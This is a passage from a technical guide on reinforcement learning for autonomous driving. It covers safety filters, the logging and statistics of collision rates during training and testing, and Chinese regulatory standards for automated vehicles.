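Without a filter, the car accelerates. A threshold of 0.001 removes accelerating and moving left, so the car holds its speed. At 0.0005 only braking remains, and at 0.00005 no action remains, so the fallback takes over. A filter can reject every action because it compares each one with a fixed level of risk, whereas the ordered objectives in the previous section always leave at least one. The designer therefore has to decide what the car does when every action is too dangerous.

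If steering and acceleration vary continuously, the filter cannot list every action, so it usually looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed.

### Action sets computed from a traffic model

Bouton and colleagues computed the risks for their intersection before training, using *model checking*, which calculates the probability that a system meets a formal requirement. The requirement was that the car not collide before completing its left turn.

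The algorithm divides positions into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 m/s. It works backwards from the states in which the car has completed the turn, calculating each action's probability of success if the car drives as safely as possible afterwards. The filter allows an action only if this probability exceeds 0.9999. If no action qualifies, the car takes the safest one.

A single grid covering the car, another vehicle and a pedestrian would have about 23 million states. The team instead solved the problem separately for the vehicle and the pedestrian, and allowed only actions that were acceptable in both solutions. If no action qualified, the car braked hard. The table shows the results of 10,000 simulations per policy with both road users present.

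| Policy | Collisions | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00% | 87.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the filter | 0.00% | 28.5 |

The random policy had learned nothing and still never collided, so the filter alone prevented collisions in this test, and learning only made the crossing faster. The filter added about six steps compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but with a single pedestrian the filtered policy was faster, at 17.2 steps against 22.7.

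The filter achieved combinations of speed and safety that tuning the collision penalty did not, because it takes safety out of the reward. The learner never receives the collision penalty, so the designer can adjust the small penalty per action to make the car faster or slower without causing more collisions.

The threshold of 0.9999 can allow a total risk above 0.01%, because each probability assumes the safest possible driving after the current step, while the learned policy may next take another action that barely meets the threshold. If it accepted a risk of 0.0001 at each of 28 steps, the total would be about 0.3%. There were no collisions in 10,000 runs, which suggests that risk did not accumulate this way here, but a designer who wants to limit the risk per trip needs a stricter threshold per step.

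The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on the model of other road users. In this model, pedestrians walk at about 1 m/s with random variation, the other driver follows simple rules, and the car knows everyone's intended route. Bouton and colleagues note that the results apply to real roads only if the model is conservative.

### A learned risk estimate for candidate paths

A learned filter needs no explicit traffic model. In *CIMRL* (2024), Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues at Nuro use a network trained on human driving to propose several paths. One critic estimates how much progress each path will make, and another estimates its future risk. A task policy chooses among the paths whose risk is below a threshold. If no path is below it, a recovery policy takes over, as in Recovery RL.

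To avoid abrupt changes near the threshold, the method also uses a form of objective suppression, which shrinks a path's progress value as its risk grows, so a path just below the threshold is already less attractive than a safer one.

The team tested the method in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded Waymo scenes:

| Method | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most probable path | 41.3% | 14.2% |
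| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| *CIMRL* | 16.8% | 21.7% |

*CIMRL* collided far less often than the imitation model but left the road more often. Booher and colleagues attribute the high rates of both failures to the proposed paths. Small errors in the car's heading build up until the imitation network proposes goals off the road, and the policy can only choose among the paths it receives. The improvement over SAC was only 1.2 percentage points. The team did not test the method without the risk threshold, so the results don't show how much the filter contributed.

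On 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's own data, *CIMRL* had 18% fewer collisions and got stuck 45% less often, apparently compared with imitation alone. Adding hand-designed backup paths reduced the time stuck by 83%, but the reduction in collisions shrank to 12%. The other traffic replayed its recorded motion, so some collisions were unavoidable once the car departed from the original drive. Nuro also ran these policies on public roads, but the paper gives no collision rate for those drives.

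The rarity of accidents also limits a learned filter. The risk critic learns from crashes and other violations, so it needs an enormous number of episodes to reliably distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. Model checking avoids this problem by relying on assumptions about traffic, which may be wrong.

### A highway filter that fails when others cut in

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) filters four actions: speed up, slow down, keep speed and change lane. At each step, a safe-distance rule similar to RSS checks the vehicles ahead and behind in the car's own lane and in the adjacent one, and the four results determine which actions the car may take. For example, if only the vehicle ahead is too close, the car may slow down or change lane. If the vehicle behind is also too close, the car may only change lane.

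The framework trains 11 networks. One chooses among all four actions, four among three actions each, and six among two each. If the filter rejects the first network's choice, a network trained without that action chooses next, and so on. When all the gaps are too small, the car keeps its speed. The paper's table of permitted actions marks this as safe, but it is a last resort because the vehicle ahead is already too close.

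In ordinary traffic on a three-lane road, the policy had no collisions and averaged 7.3 m/s. In a harder test with forced lane changes by vehicles in the adjacent lane, it collided in 13.4% of episodes, although its average speed fell only to 6.7 m/s. When the car came within 0, 5 or 10 metres of such a vehicle, with the threshold chosen at random, the vehicle could change lane regardless of the gap. It did so with a probability of 1 in 9 for aggressive drivers, 1 in 27 for cautious ones and zero for normal ones, and at most once per episode.

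The filter's design probably explains this. It restricts the car's lane changes when there are vehicles in the adjacent lane, but it does not stop the car from speeding up beside them. It treats an adjacent vehicle as being in the car's lane only when that vehicle nears the lane boundary, and by then the gap may already be too short.

A comparison on a two-lane road supports this explanation. The table gives the share of test episodes with a collision.

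| Method | Ordinary traffic | Forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a filter | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| Lagrangian cost limit | 3.1% | 62.1% |
| Takeover by a rule-based driver | 10.9% | 21.9% |
| Simple action filter | 0% | 62.0% |
| Simple filter with the added lane rules | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full framework | 0% | 7.1% |

The simple filter tries actions from best to worst and takes the first one that passes the distance check. It looked perfect in ordinary traffic but failed in most episodes once other drivers cut in. Adding lane rules, including rules for vehicles near the boundary, removed most of those failures. A better description of traffic therefore helped much more than the 11 networks did.

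Yan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method avoids all collisions in training and deployment, which their results contradict. They also report no collisions while training with forced lane changes on the two-lane road, but a 7.1% collision rate in testing, and do not explain the difference. The tests were easy in other ways, since the simulator gave the car exact positions and the car's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), far below normal highway speed.

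### What the policy learns behind a filter

A filter that works during training prevents the policy from learning the penalty for a crash. If the policy proposes accelerating towards a truck and the filter brakes instead, the car avoids a crash and receives an ordinary reward. An algorithm such as PPO must record the proposed action, so it attributes the result of braking to acceleration. After many such steps, it treats accelerating towards trucks as harmless. The critic's estimates are also unreliable in the dangerous states that the filter keeps the car out of, as Bouton and colleagues acknowledge.

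Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this dependence with a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt, for a maximum return of 250. During training, the team subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of each correction the filter made. They then tested each policy with the filter on and off, averaging over five training runs:

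| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policies trained with penalties of 1 and 10 look almost the same with the filter on, and neither violated any limit. When the filter was turned off, the policy trained with a penalty of 1 could barely follow the path, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 still flew well. Every policy violated some limits without the filter, so even one that rarely needs correction is not safe by itself. The team therefore advises against removing the filter after training.

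When trained with the filter, the drone broke its limits in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% when trained without the filter or any penalty for violations. Training with the filter also took fewer steps, though each step took about five times as long to compute.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests lifting the filter gradually as the policy becomes safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a reason not to worry about dependence on the filter. It proves that a policy trained without knowledge of the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, as long as the same filter stays in place. But the proof assumes that the filter never lets the system leave the safe set. The 13.4% collision rate on the highway shows what can happen when that assumption fails, and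 a policy that has never learned to avoid danger provides no backup.

### Counting interventions

A collision rate measured with the filter on measures the policy and the filter together. Suppose two policies have had no collisions in testing, but the filter corrects the first once per 100 km and the second ten times per kilometre. If the filter misses one unsafe action in 10,000, the first policy carries out an unsafe action about once per million kilometres and the second about once per 1,000 km. This difference may take a long time to appear in the collision count, but it appears in the intervention count within a few hundred kilometres.

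A useful log records how often the filter changed an action, by how much, in what situation, and how often the fallback took over. A team should also test the policy in simulation with the filter off, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did. Frequent corrections can come from a reckless policy or from an overly cautious filter that also corrects good driving, while infrequent ones may mean that the filter misses dangerous actions or that the car hardly moves.

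Penalizing interventions reintroduces the problem of choosing a weight. In a simulated navigation task, *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on their frequency. At 0.1, the agent prioritized avoiding interventions over everything else, and its performance collapsed. The designer can instead limit how many interventions the policy may cause per kilometre. Interventions are much more frequent than crashes, so the learner can estimate their rate well enough to check it against the limit.

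## Tracking collision rates during training and before release

A team that logs collisions throughout training can notice a rising rate while it can still return to an earlier version of the policy. The log should hold raw counts, because a team that keeps only a weighted score cannot later recover the counts or compute a score with different weights.

### The procedure in order

1. Before training, the team writes down what counts as a collision and as a near miss, and sets the highest collision rate it will accept.
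2. It sets aside three groups of scenarios that the policy never trains on. One is for regular evaluations, one for comparing saved versions of the policy (*checkpoints*), and one for the final test.
3. At fixed intervals, such as every 20 million steps, it saves a checkpoint and runs it through the evaluation scenarios with learning switched off.
4. It logs the measurements listed below and checks them against its rules for pausing the run.
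5. After training, it compares the best checkpoints on the second group of scenarios and chooses one by collision rate first.
6. It tests the chosen checkpoint once on the third group, and separately in rare and hostile situations.
7. It moves on to track and road tests, and keeps counting crashes after release.

The collision count from training cannot replace step 3. A learner picks some actions at random to explore, so it crashes more often than the finished policy would. In self-play, the other cars also change with every update, so collisions may fall only because those cars have become better at getting out of the way. Each evaluation therefore needs the same scenarios and surrounding drivers, and the policy should choose its actions as it would on the road.

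### What to log at each evaluation

| Measurement | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each objective on its own, without weights | extra progress that hides extra collisions |
| Share of episodes with a collision, and collisions per kilometre | an apparent change in safety that comes from longer or shorter drives |
| Cause of every episode end | one kind of failure replacing another, or a car that waits until time runs out |
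| Near misses | shrinking margins before the crash count rises |
| Impact speed and type of road user | fewer but more serious crashes |
| Filter interventions and fallbacks | a reckless policy behind a working filter |
| Total crashes during training | a method that needs many crashes to learn, or a cost critic with too few examples |
| Results for each type of scenario | a dangerous junction hidden by a good average |
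| Results for each random seed | a good result that came from one lucky run |

Collision rates per episode and per kilometre are both necessary because they can rank policies differently. A policy that drives 300 metres per episode and collides in 0.5% of episodes has about 17 collisions per 1,000 km. Another that drives 900 metres per episode and collides in 0.9% of episodes has a higher rate per episode but only 10 collisions per 1,000 km. If a crash ends the episode, each episode can record at most one collision, so the team should log whether crashes end episodes alongside the rate.

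The recorded reasons for an episode ending should include at least collision, road departure, arrival, time limit and simulator error. If the share of episodes ending in a collision falls by two percentage points and the share reaching the time limit rises by two, the car has probably learned to wait. If road departures rise instead, it may be swerving off the road to avoid other cars, as in the intersection experiments of Abouelazm and colleagues.

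Random seeds set the network's starting weights and the order of its experience. Three runs that differ only in their seeds might end with collision rates of 0.6%, 0.7% and 2.6%. The average, 1.3%, isn't close to any of them. The team can release the best of the three policies, but retraining may produce one like the third.

The team should also keep a watchable recording of every crash and near miss. It could follow the rules for low-speed driverless vehicles in Yantai, China, which require data from at least 90 seconds before a crash to 30 seconds after it, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that its author compiled with help from language models. In a simulator, saving the scenario, the seed and the checkpoint is often enough to replay the whole episode.

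### An example log

The highway car from the first section earns 0.01 points per metre and loses 20 points per crash. The log below shows one training run with an action filter on. Each evaluation has 5,000 episodes, and in 500 of them another car cuts in sharply. All figures are illustrative.

| Training steps | 20 million | 40 million | 60 million | 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarized return | 6.40 | 7.20 | 7.74 | 8.12 |
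| Metres per episode | 700 | 760 | 820 | 870 |
| Comfort and rule penalties | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Episodes with a collision | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Collisions per 1,000 km | 17 | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Episodes with a near miss | 6.0% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| Average impact speed (m/s) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Filter interventions per km | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Collisions in 500 cut-ins | 20 | 10 | 25 | 55 |
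| Collisions in 4,500 other episodes | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The return rises at every evaluation. The car improves in every respect for the first 40 million steps, but over the next 40 million its collision rate rises from 0.6% to 1.5%. Over 5,000 episodes, that means 45 extra collisions, which subtract 900 points from the return, while the extra distance adds 5,500. The return would have fallen only if the penalty had exceeded about 122 points per collision.

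The last two rows show that the whole increase in collisions comes from cut-in scenarios, because collisions in other scenarios stay at 20 from 40 million steps onwards. The policy has learned to drive faster and closer to other cars, which increases its reward until one of them changes lane. The higher impact speeds and more frequent filter interventions fit this explanation.

### When to pause a run

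Collision counts vary by chance, so a team needs a rule for deciding which changes to take seriously. For rare events, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, and the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. Between 40 and 60 million steps, collisions rise from 30 to 45. This difference of 15 is 1.7 times its standard error of 8.7, so it could be due to chance. Episodes with a near miss rise from 155 to 240, a difference of 4.3 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

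A workable set of rules is to pause the run if any of these happens:

- The collision count exceeds the best earlier count by more than two standard errors.
- Near misses or filter interventions rise by more than two standard errors, and collisions also rise.
- Collisions in one type of scenario rise by more than two standard errors.
- The distance per episode falls sharply, which suggests that the car is learning to stay parked.

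These thresholds are a matter of judgment, not an established standard. They should apply only once the policy can drive, for example after its collision rate first falls below 5%, because an untrained policy crashes in most episodes.

In the example, the second and third rules would both pause the run at 60 million steps. The team then repeats the evaluation with new seeds, because frequent checks produce false alarms. With 20 types of scenario and no real change in any of them, the chance that the measured collision rate rises by more than two standard errors in at least one is over a third. A false alarm requires one more evaluation, which takes little compute compared with another 20 million steps of training in the wrong direction.

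If the second evaluation confirms the rise, the team watches the recordings, returns to the checkpoint from 40 million steps and changes the training setup before resuming. It could add more cut-ins to the training scenarios, include cars in the next lane in the risk signal, or set a cost limit for cut-ins. Resuming with the same reward would probably produce the same result, because the faster policy would still earn a higher reward.

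### Choosing a checkpoint by collision rate first

Many training programs save the checkpoint with the highest return by default, which here would be the one from 80 million steps. A safer order of selection is:

1. Reject every checkpoint that exceeds the acceptable collision rate, overall or in any required type of scenario.
2. Take the checkpoint with the lowest collision rate.
3. If others are too close to separate, test them on more episodes, then compare near misses and impact speeds.
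4. Use progress and comfort only to choose among checkpoints that are still level.

If no checkpoint passes the first step, none is ready for release, and the remaining steps only identify the best one to train further. In the example, the collision rates of the checkpoints from 40 and 60 million training steps are within two standard errors of each other, but the earlier checkpoint has fewer near misses and lower impact speeds. It still has one collision per 127 km, so it is a starting point for more training.

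Choosing the best of many checkpoints also makes the selected one look safer than it is. If 20 checkpoints all have a true collision rate of 1% and each is tested on 1,000 episodes, they will average about ten collisions each, but the lowest count will typically be about five. The team would then report a collision rate of 0.5%, half the true rate. A final test on unused scenarios corrects this, provided that the team runs it only once. Repeating the test with new checkpoints turns it into another round of selection.

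### The GPUDrive results

The 2025 self-play experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues in the GPUDrive simulator show how much a collision rate depends on what a team counts. In an average unseen scene, 99.81% of agents reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Yet in 8.95% of the 10,000 scenes, at least one agent failed in one of these ways. (The paper gives the number of such scenes as 896 in one place and 862 in another.)

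These figures are compatible because a scene can contain many agents, and most unsolved scenes had a single failure. If few agents failed in more than one way, about one in ten agents failed in an average unsolved scene. The 0.44% figure is more relevant for one car in traffic, but the 9% matters more to an engineer using these agents as the surrounding traffic in a test of another car, because any failure can spoil the test.

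Averaging by scene also affects the collision rate, because one collision counts as 50% in a scene with two agents but only 10% in a scene with ten. On the training scenes, the average by scene was 0.38%, while the share of all agents that collided appears to have been 0.26%. The headline rates also include agents that began right next to their goals and only had to stay there. Without them, the collision rate was 0.5%.

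The team estimates that agents crash about once every 30 minutes. This matches the 0.5% rate if each agent drives for the full nine seconds of an episode, since one collision in 200 agent episodes is then one per 1,800 seconds. But agents leave the scene when they reach their goals, so they drive for less than nine seconds on average. If the average were six seconds, they would crash once every 20 minutes. The paper cites one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, or one every 620 hours at an average of 40 km/h. The definitions of a crash differ, but not by enough to explain a factor of more than 1,000.

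Comparisons with other methods need the same care. Cornelisse and colleagues say their approach reduces collisions and road departures at least 15-fold compared with leading imitation models. But they report a collision rate of 5–6% for those models, which is only 11 to 14 times their own rate of 0.44%.

They logged training well, plotting goals reached, collisions and road departures separately throughout, with a logarithmic scale for the last four hours. A drop from 1% to 0.5% is almost invisible on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, but the logarithmic scale showed that the agents were still improving. They also compared collision rates in training scenes (0.38%) and unseen scenes (0.44%). The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so there is no clear sign that the agents had merely memorized their training scenes.

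In the worst 0.5% of scenes for each type of failure, collisions clustered at intersections, on fast highways and in crowded scenes. Rare road layouts such as roundabouts, tight corners and parking lots also led to failures, especially for large vehicles. Some agents had distant goals and tried to squeeze past others before the nine seconds ran out. These failures are partly a result of the test's time limit, since a real driver would arrive late instead.

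### How many episodes a claim needs

A test without a single collision does not show that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 clean episodes, the limit is 0.1%. A policy that really collided in 0.1% of episodes would have only a 5% chance of such a clean test. If collisions do occur, the limit rises and the team needs more episodes to support the same claim:

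| Collisions in n episodes | 95% upper limit | Episodes needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 7,750 |

The team has to fix the number of episodes, n, in advance. If it adds episodes only when the result is disappointing and stops as soon as the limit looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

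The episodes must also be independent. A team that runs 300 scenarios ten times each has 3,000 episodes, but if each scenario gives the same result every time, the team has only 300 independent results and the limit is 1%. Changing the random seeds helps only if it changes the traffic in ways that could affect whether the policy collides. Running new scenarios is usually more informative than repeating old ones.

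The same formula works for distance. The Yantai rules generally require 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated driving before a commercial trial, without a crash for which the operator is mainly responsible. Driving 1,000 km without such a crash supports a rate below one per 333 km. This is a useful check for gross faults, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the vehicle is as safe as a human driver. Cornelisse and colleagues cite an American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. Supporting a rate below that takes 2.4 million km without a crash. At half a kilometre per episode, that is 4.8 million episodes, which a fast simulator can provide.

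Comparing two policies usually takes more data than checking one against a limit. For collision rates p₁ and p₂, the number of episodes for each policy is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Distinguishing collision rates of 0.5% and 1% takes about 4,700 episodes per policy, while 0.05% and 0.1% take about 47,000, and 0.9% and 1% take about 148,000. Many published comparisons in driving research use far fewer episodes than they need. Lian and colleagues ran roughly 100 test episodes per learner, which could establish a drop from 44% to 9% but not a difference of a few percentage points.

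Running both policies on the same scenarios reduces the noise in the comparison, because scenarios where both crash or both succeed don't affect the difference in collisions. If one policy collides in 47 of 4,700 scenarios and the other in 24, and 20 of these scenarios are the same, only the 27 collisions unique to the first policy and the 4 unique to the second affect the difference. The difference is still 23, but its standard error falls from 8.4 to 5.6.

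### Importance sampling

Some situations are too rare to meet by chance in an affordable test. *Importance sampling* makes them more common in the test, then gives each result less weight to compensate:

weight = frequency in real traffic / frequency in the test

If a sharp cut-in happens in one episode in 1,000, and the policy collides in 5% of these episodes and never otherwise, its true collision rate is 0.005%, or one episode in 20,000. An ordinary test of 10,000 episodes would probably contain no collisions. If the team puts a sharp cut-in into half of those 10,000 episodes, it will see about 250 collisions. Each collision is weighted by the cut-in's true frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated collision rate is then 250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.005%, give or take about 6% of that value. An ordinary test would need about 5 million episodes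 for the same precision.

The method gives the right answer on average only if the weights are right and the test includes every situation in which the policy might crash. If cut-ins actually happen in one episode in 200, the estimate is too low by a factor of five, and running more episodes does not correct it. Frequencies from one city or season may be wrong for another.

The estimate can also understate the risk in ordinary driving. The test above contains 5,000 ordinary episodes, each with a weight of about 2. If none has a collision, they add nothing to the estimate. But 5,000 episodes without a collision only support a rate below 0.06% in ordinary driving, which is twelve times the total that the team would report. The small margin of error applies only to the cut-ins. A team should therefore give separate upper limits for the situations it tested often and for everything else.

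### Adversarial scenarios

An adversarial test searches directly for situations that lead to a crash. An algorithm changes the speed, timing or path of the other road users, runs the episode, keeps the changes that brought the car closer to a crash, and repeats. A second learned policy can replace this hand-written search by controlling another car and receiving a reward for causing a collision.

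Adversarial search finds faults quickly, but the share of its episodes that end in a crash depends on how hard the algorithm searches and what it may change, so it is not a collision rate. A driver who swerves into the car from half a metre away will cause a crash whatever the policy does, so an unrestricted search makes any policy look dangerous. Limiting other road users' acceleration, penalising improbable behaviour and checking that the car could have avoided the crash all reduce this bias.

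A search can also miss faults, because it often keeps finding variations of the first weakness it discovers. If the team fixes that weakness and the search then finds nothing, the policy may still have a different kind of fault. The team can get better coverage by running several searches from different starting points and keeping the hand-designed scenarios.

Yan and colleagues' filtered policy had a 13.4% collision rate under forced lane changes, a weakness that did not appear in ordinary traffic. This rate, too, applies only to the chosen mix of drivers and is not an estimate of how often the car would crash on a real highway.

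Cornelisse and colleagues designed a small test of unusual situations by hand, using 13 scenes with 27 agents. They moved the goals behind the agents, which forced them to turn round or reverse. The share of agents that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the collision rate rose from 0 to 10%. After 15 minutes of further training on those 13 scenes, all agents reached their goals. This shows that the policy could learn the manoeuvre, but not that it would manage a U-turn on a road it had never seen. Once a team trains on difficult scenarios, it needs new ones for testing. It should also rerun the ordinary evaluation, because additional training can damage skills the policy already had.

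Crashes can also come from errors in the simulated traffic. If the other cars sometimes crash on their own, engineers have to separate these failures from those of the policy they are testing. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of time if one scenario in ten contains unintended behaviour. Their own agents are close to that level, failing to fully solve 9% of scenes.

### Simulation and road evidence

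A simulator lets a team repeat a situation exactly, switch the filter off and count every contact. But its collision rates depend on how well it models sensors, road surfaces and other people. Data from real roads doesn't have this problem, though crashes are rare and organizations record them differently.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, show how much work it takes to compare the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers fairly. Their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, covered Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within a defined area without relying on a person to take over. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government, including minor ones that a human driver would not report to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of crashes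 involving driverless vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They then divided the number of crashes by the distance driven and compared this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years.

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in police-reportable crashes 68% less often per mile than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The last figure is useful because a car that brakes abruptly can cause other vehicles to hit it from behind. A team that logs only collisions where its policy is at fault would miss this problem.

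A different definition of a crash could have reversed the main result. Only 22% of all reported Level 4 crashes were police-reportable, even counting the doubtful cases. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless cars, counting every reported incident would have put their rate at 1.45 times the human one (0.32 / 0.22) instead of 0.32 times. However, human drivers do not report every crash they should, so the human rate is probably too low.

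The study is a good example of monitoring outcomes, but it is not evidence for reinforcement learning. The crash rate reflects the whole vehicle and how Waymo operates it, including its sensors, its maps and where Waymo chooses to drive. The findings also apply only to the vehicles studied. A team that releases a new policy cannot count the old policy's mileage as evidence that the new one is safe, because the new policy may have faults the old one did not.

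Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash descriptions by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. A company can make the task easier by recording the impact speed, the type of crash and the other party in fixed categories from the start. If it uses the same categories in simulation, it can also check whether the crashes it predicted match those on the road.

### What a safety case must show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. China has made this kind of safety documentation part of a binding standard, GB 44721-2026. It is the country's first mandatory national standard for Level 4 vehicles and for Level 3 vehicles, in which a person must take over when the system prompts them. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* explains that China published the standard on 30 July 2026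 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

The standard requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, according to the ministry's description as summarized in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. This is stricter than matching the average human crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A crash rate 68% below that average therefore does not by itself show that a vehicle meets the standard.

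For approval, inspectors review the manufacturer's safety management, examine its safety file, and have an independent laboratory confirm the results in simulation, on a track and on the road. The manufacturer must also do its own testing in all three settings before deployment. Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that the required safety management also covers vehicles in operation, so the manufacturer's duties continue after deployment.

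According to the law firm Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), the draft standard would require the manufacturer, in its safety case, to describe the system's functions and architecture, identify hazards, explain how it verified the system, and set out its claims, arguments and evidence.

A collision log can supply much of that evidence. For the highway car, developers might claim that the policy collides in fewer than one in 1,000 sharp cut-ins. They could support this with 3,000 independent simulated cut-ins without a collision, the intervention count, and the results with the filter off. They also have to explain why the simulated cut-ins resemble real ones, which the collision count cannot establish. Track tests and recordings of real cut-ins can help show this.

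A scalarized return of 8.12 would be useless in such a file because it does not correspond to any hazard. Intervention rates, however, are starting to appear in official criteria. In September 2026, the city of Tianjin published draft criteria for assessing vehicles before commercial trials. They include test mileage, the rate of critical interventions and the crash rate, as well as tests in simulation and on a closed course.
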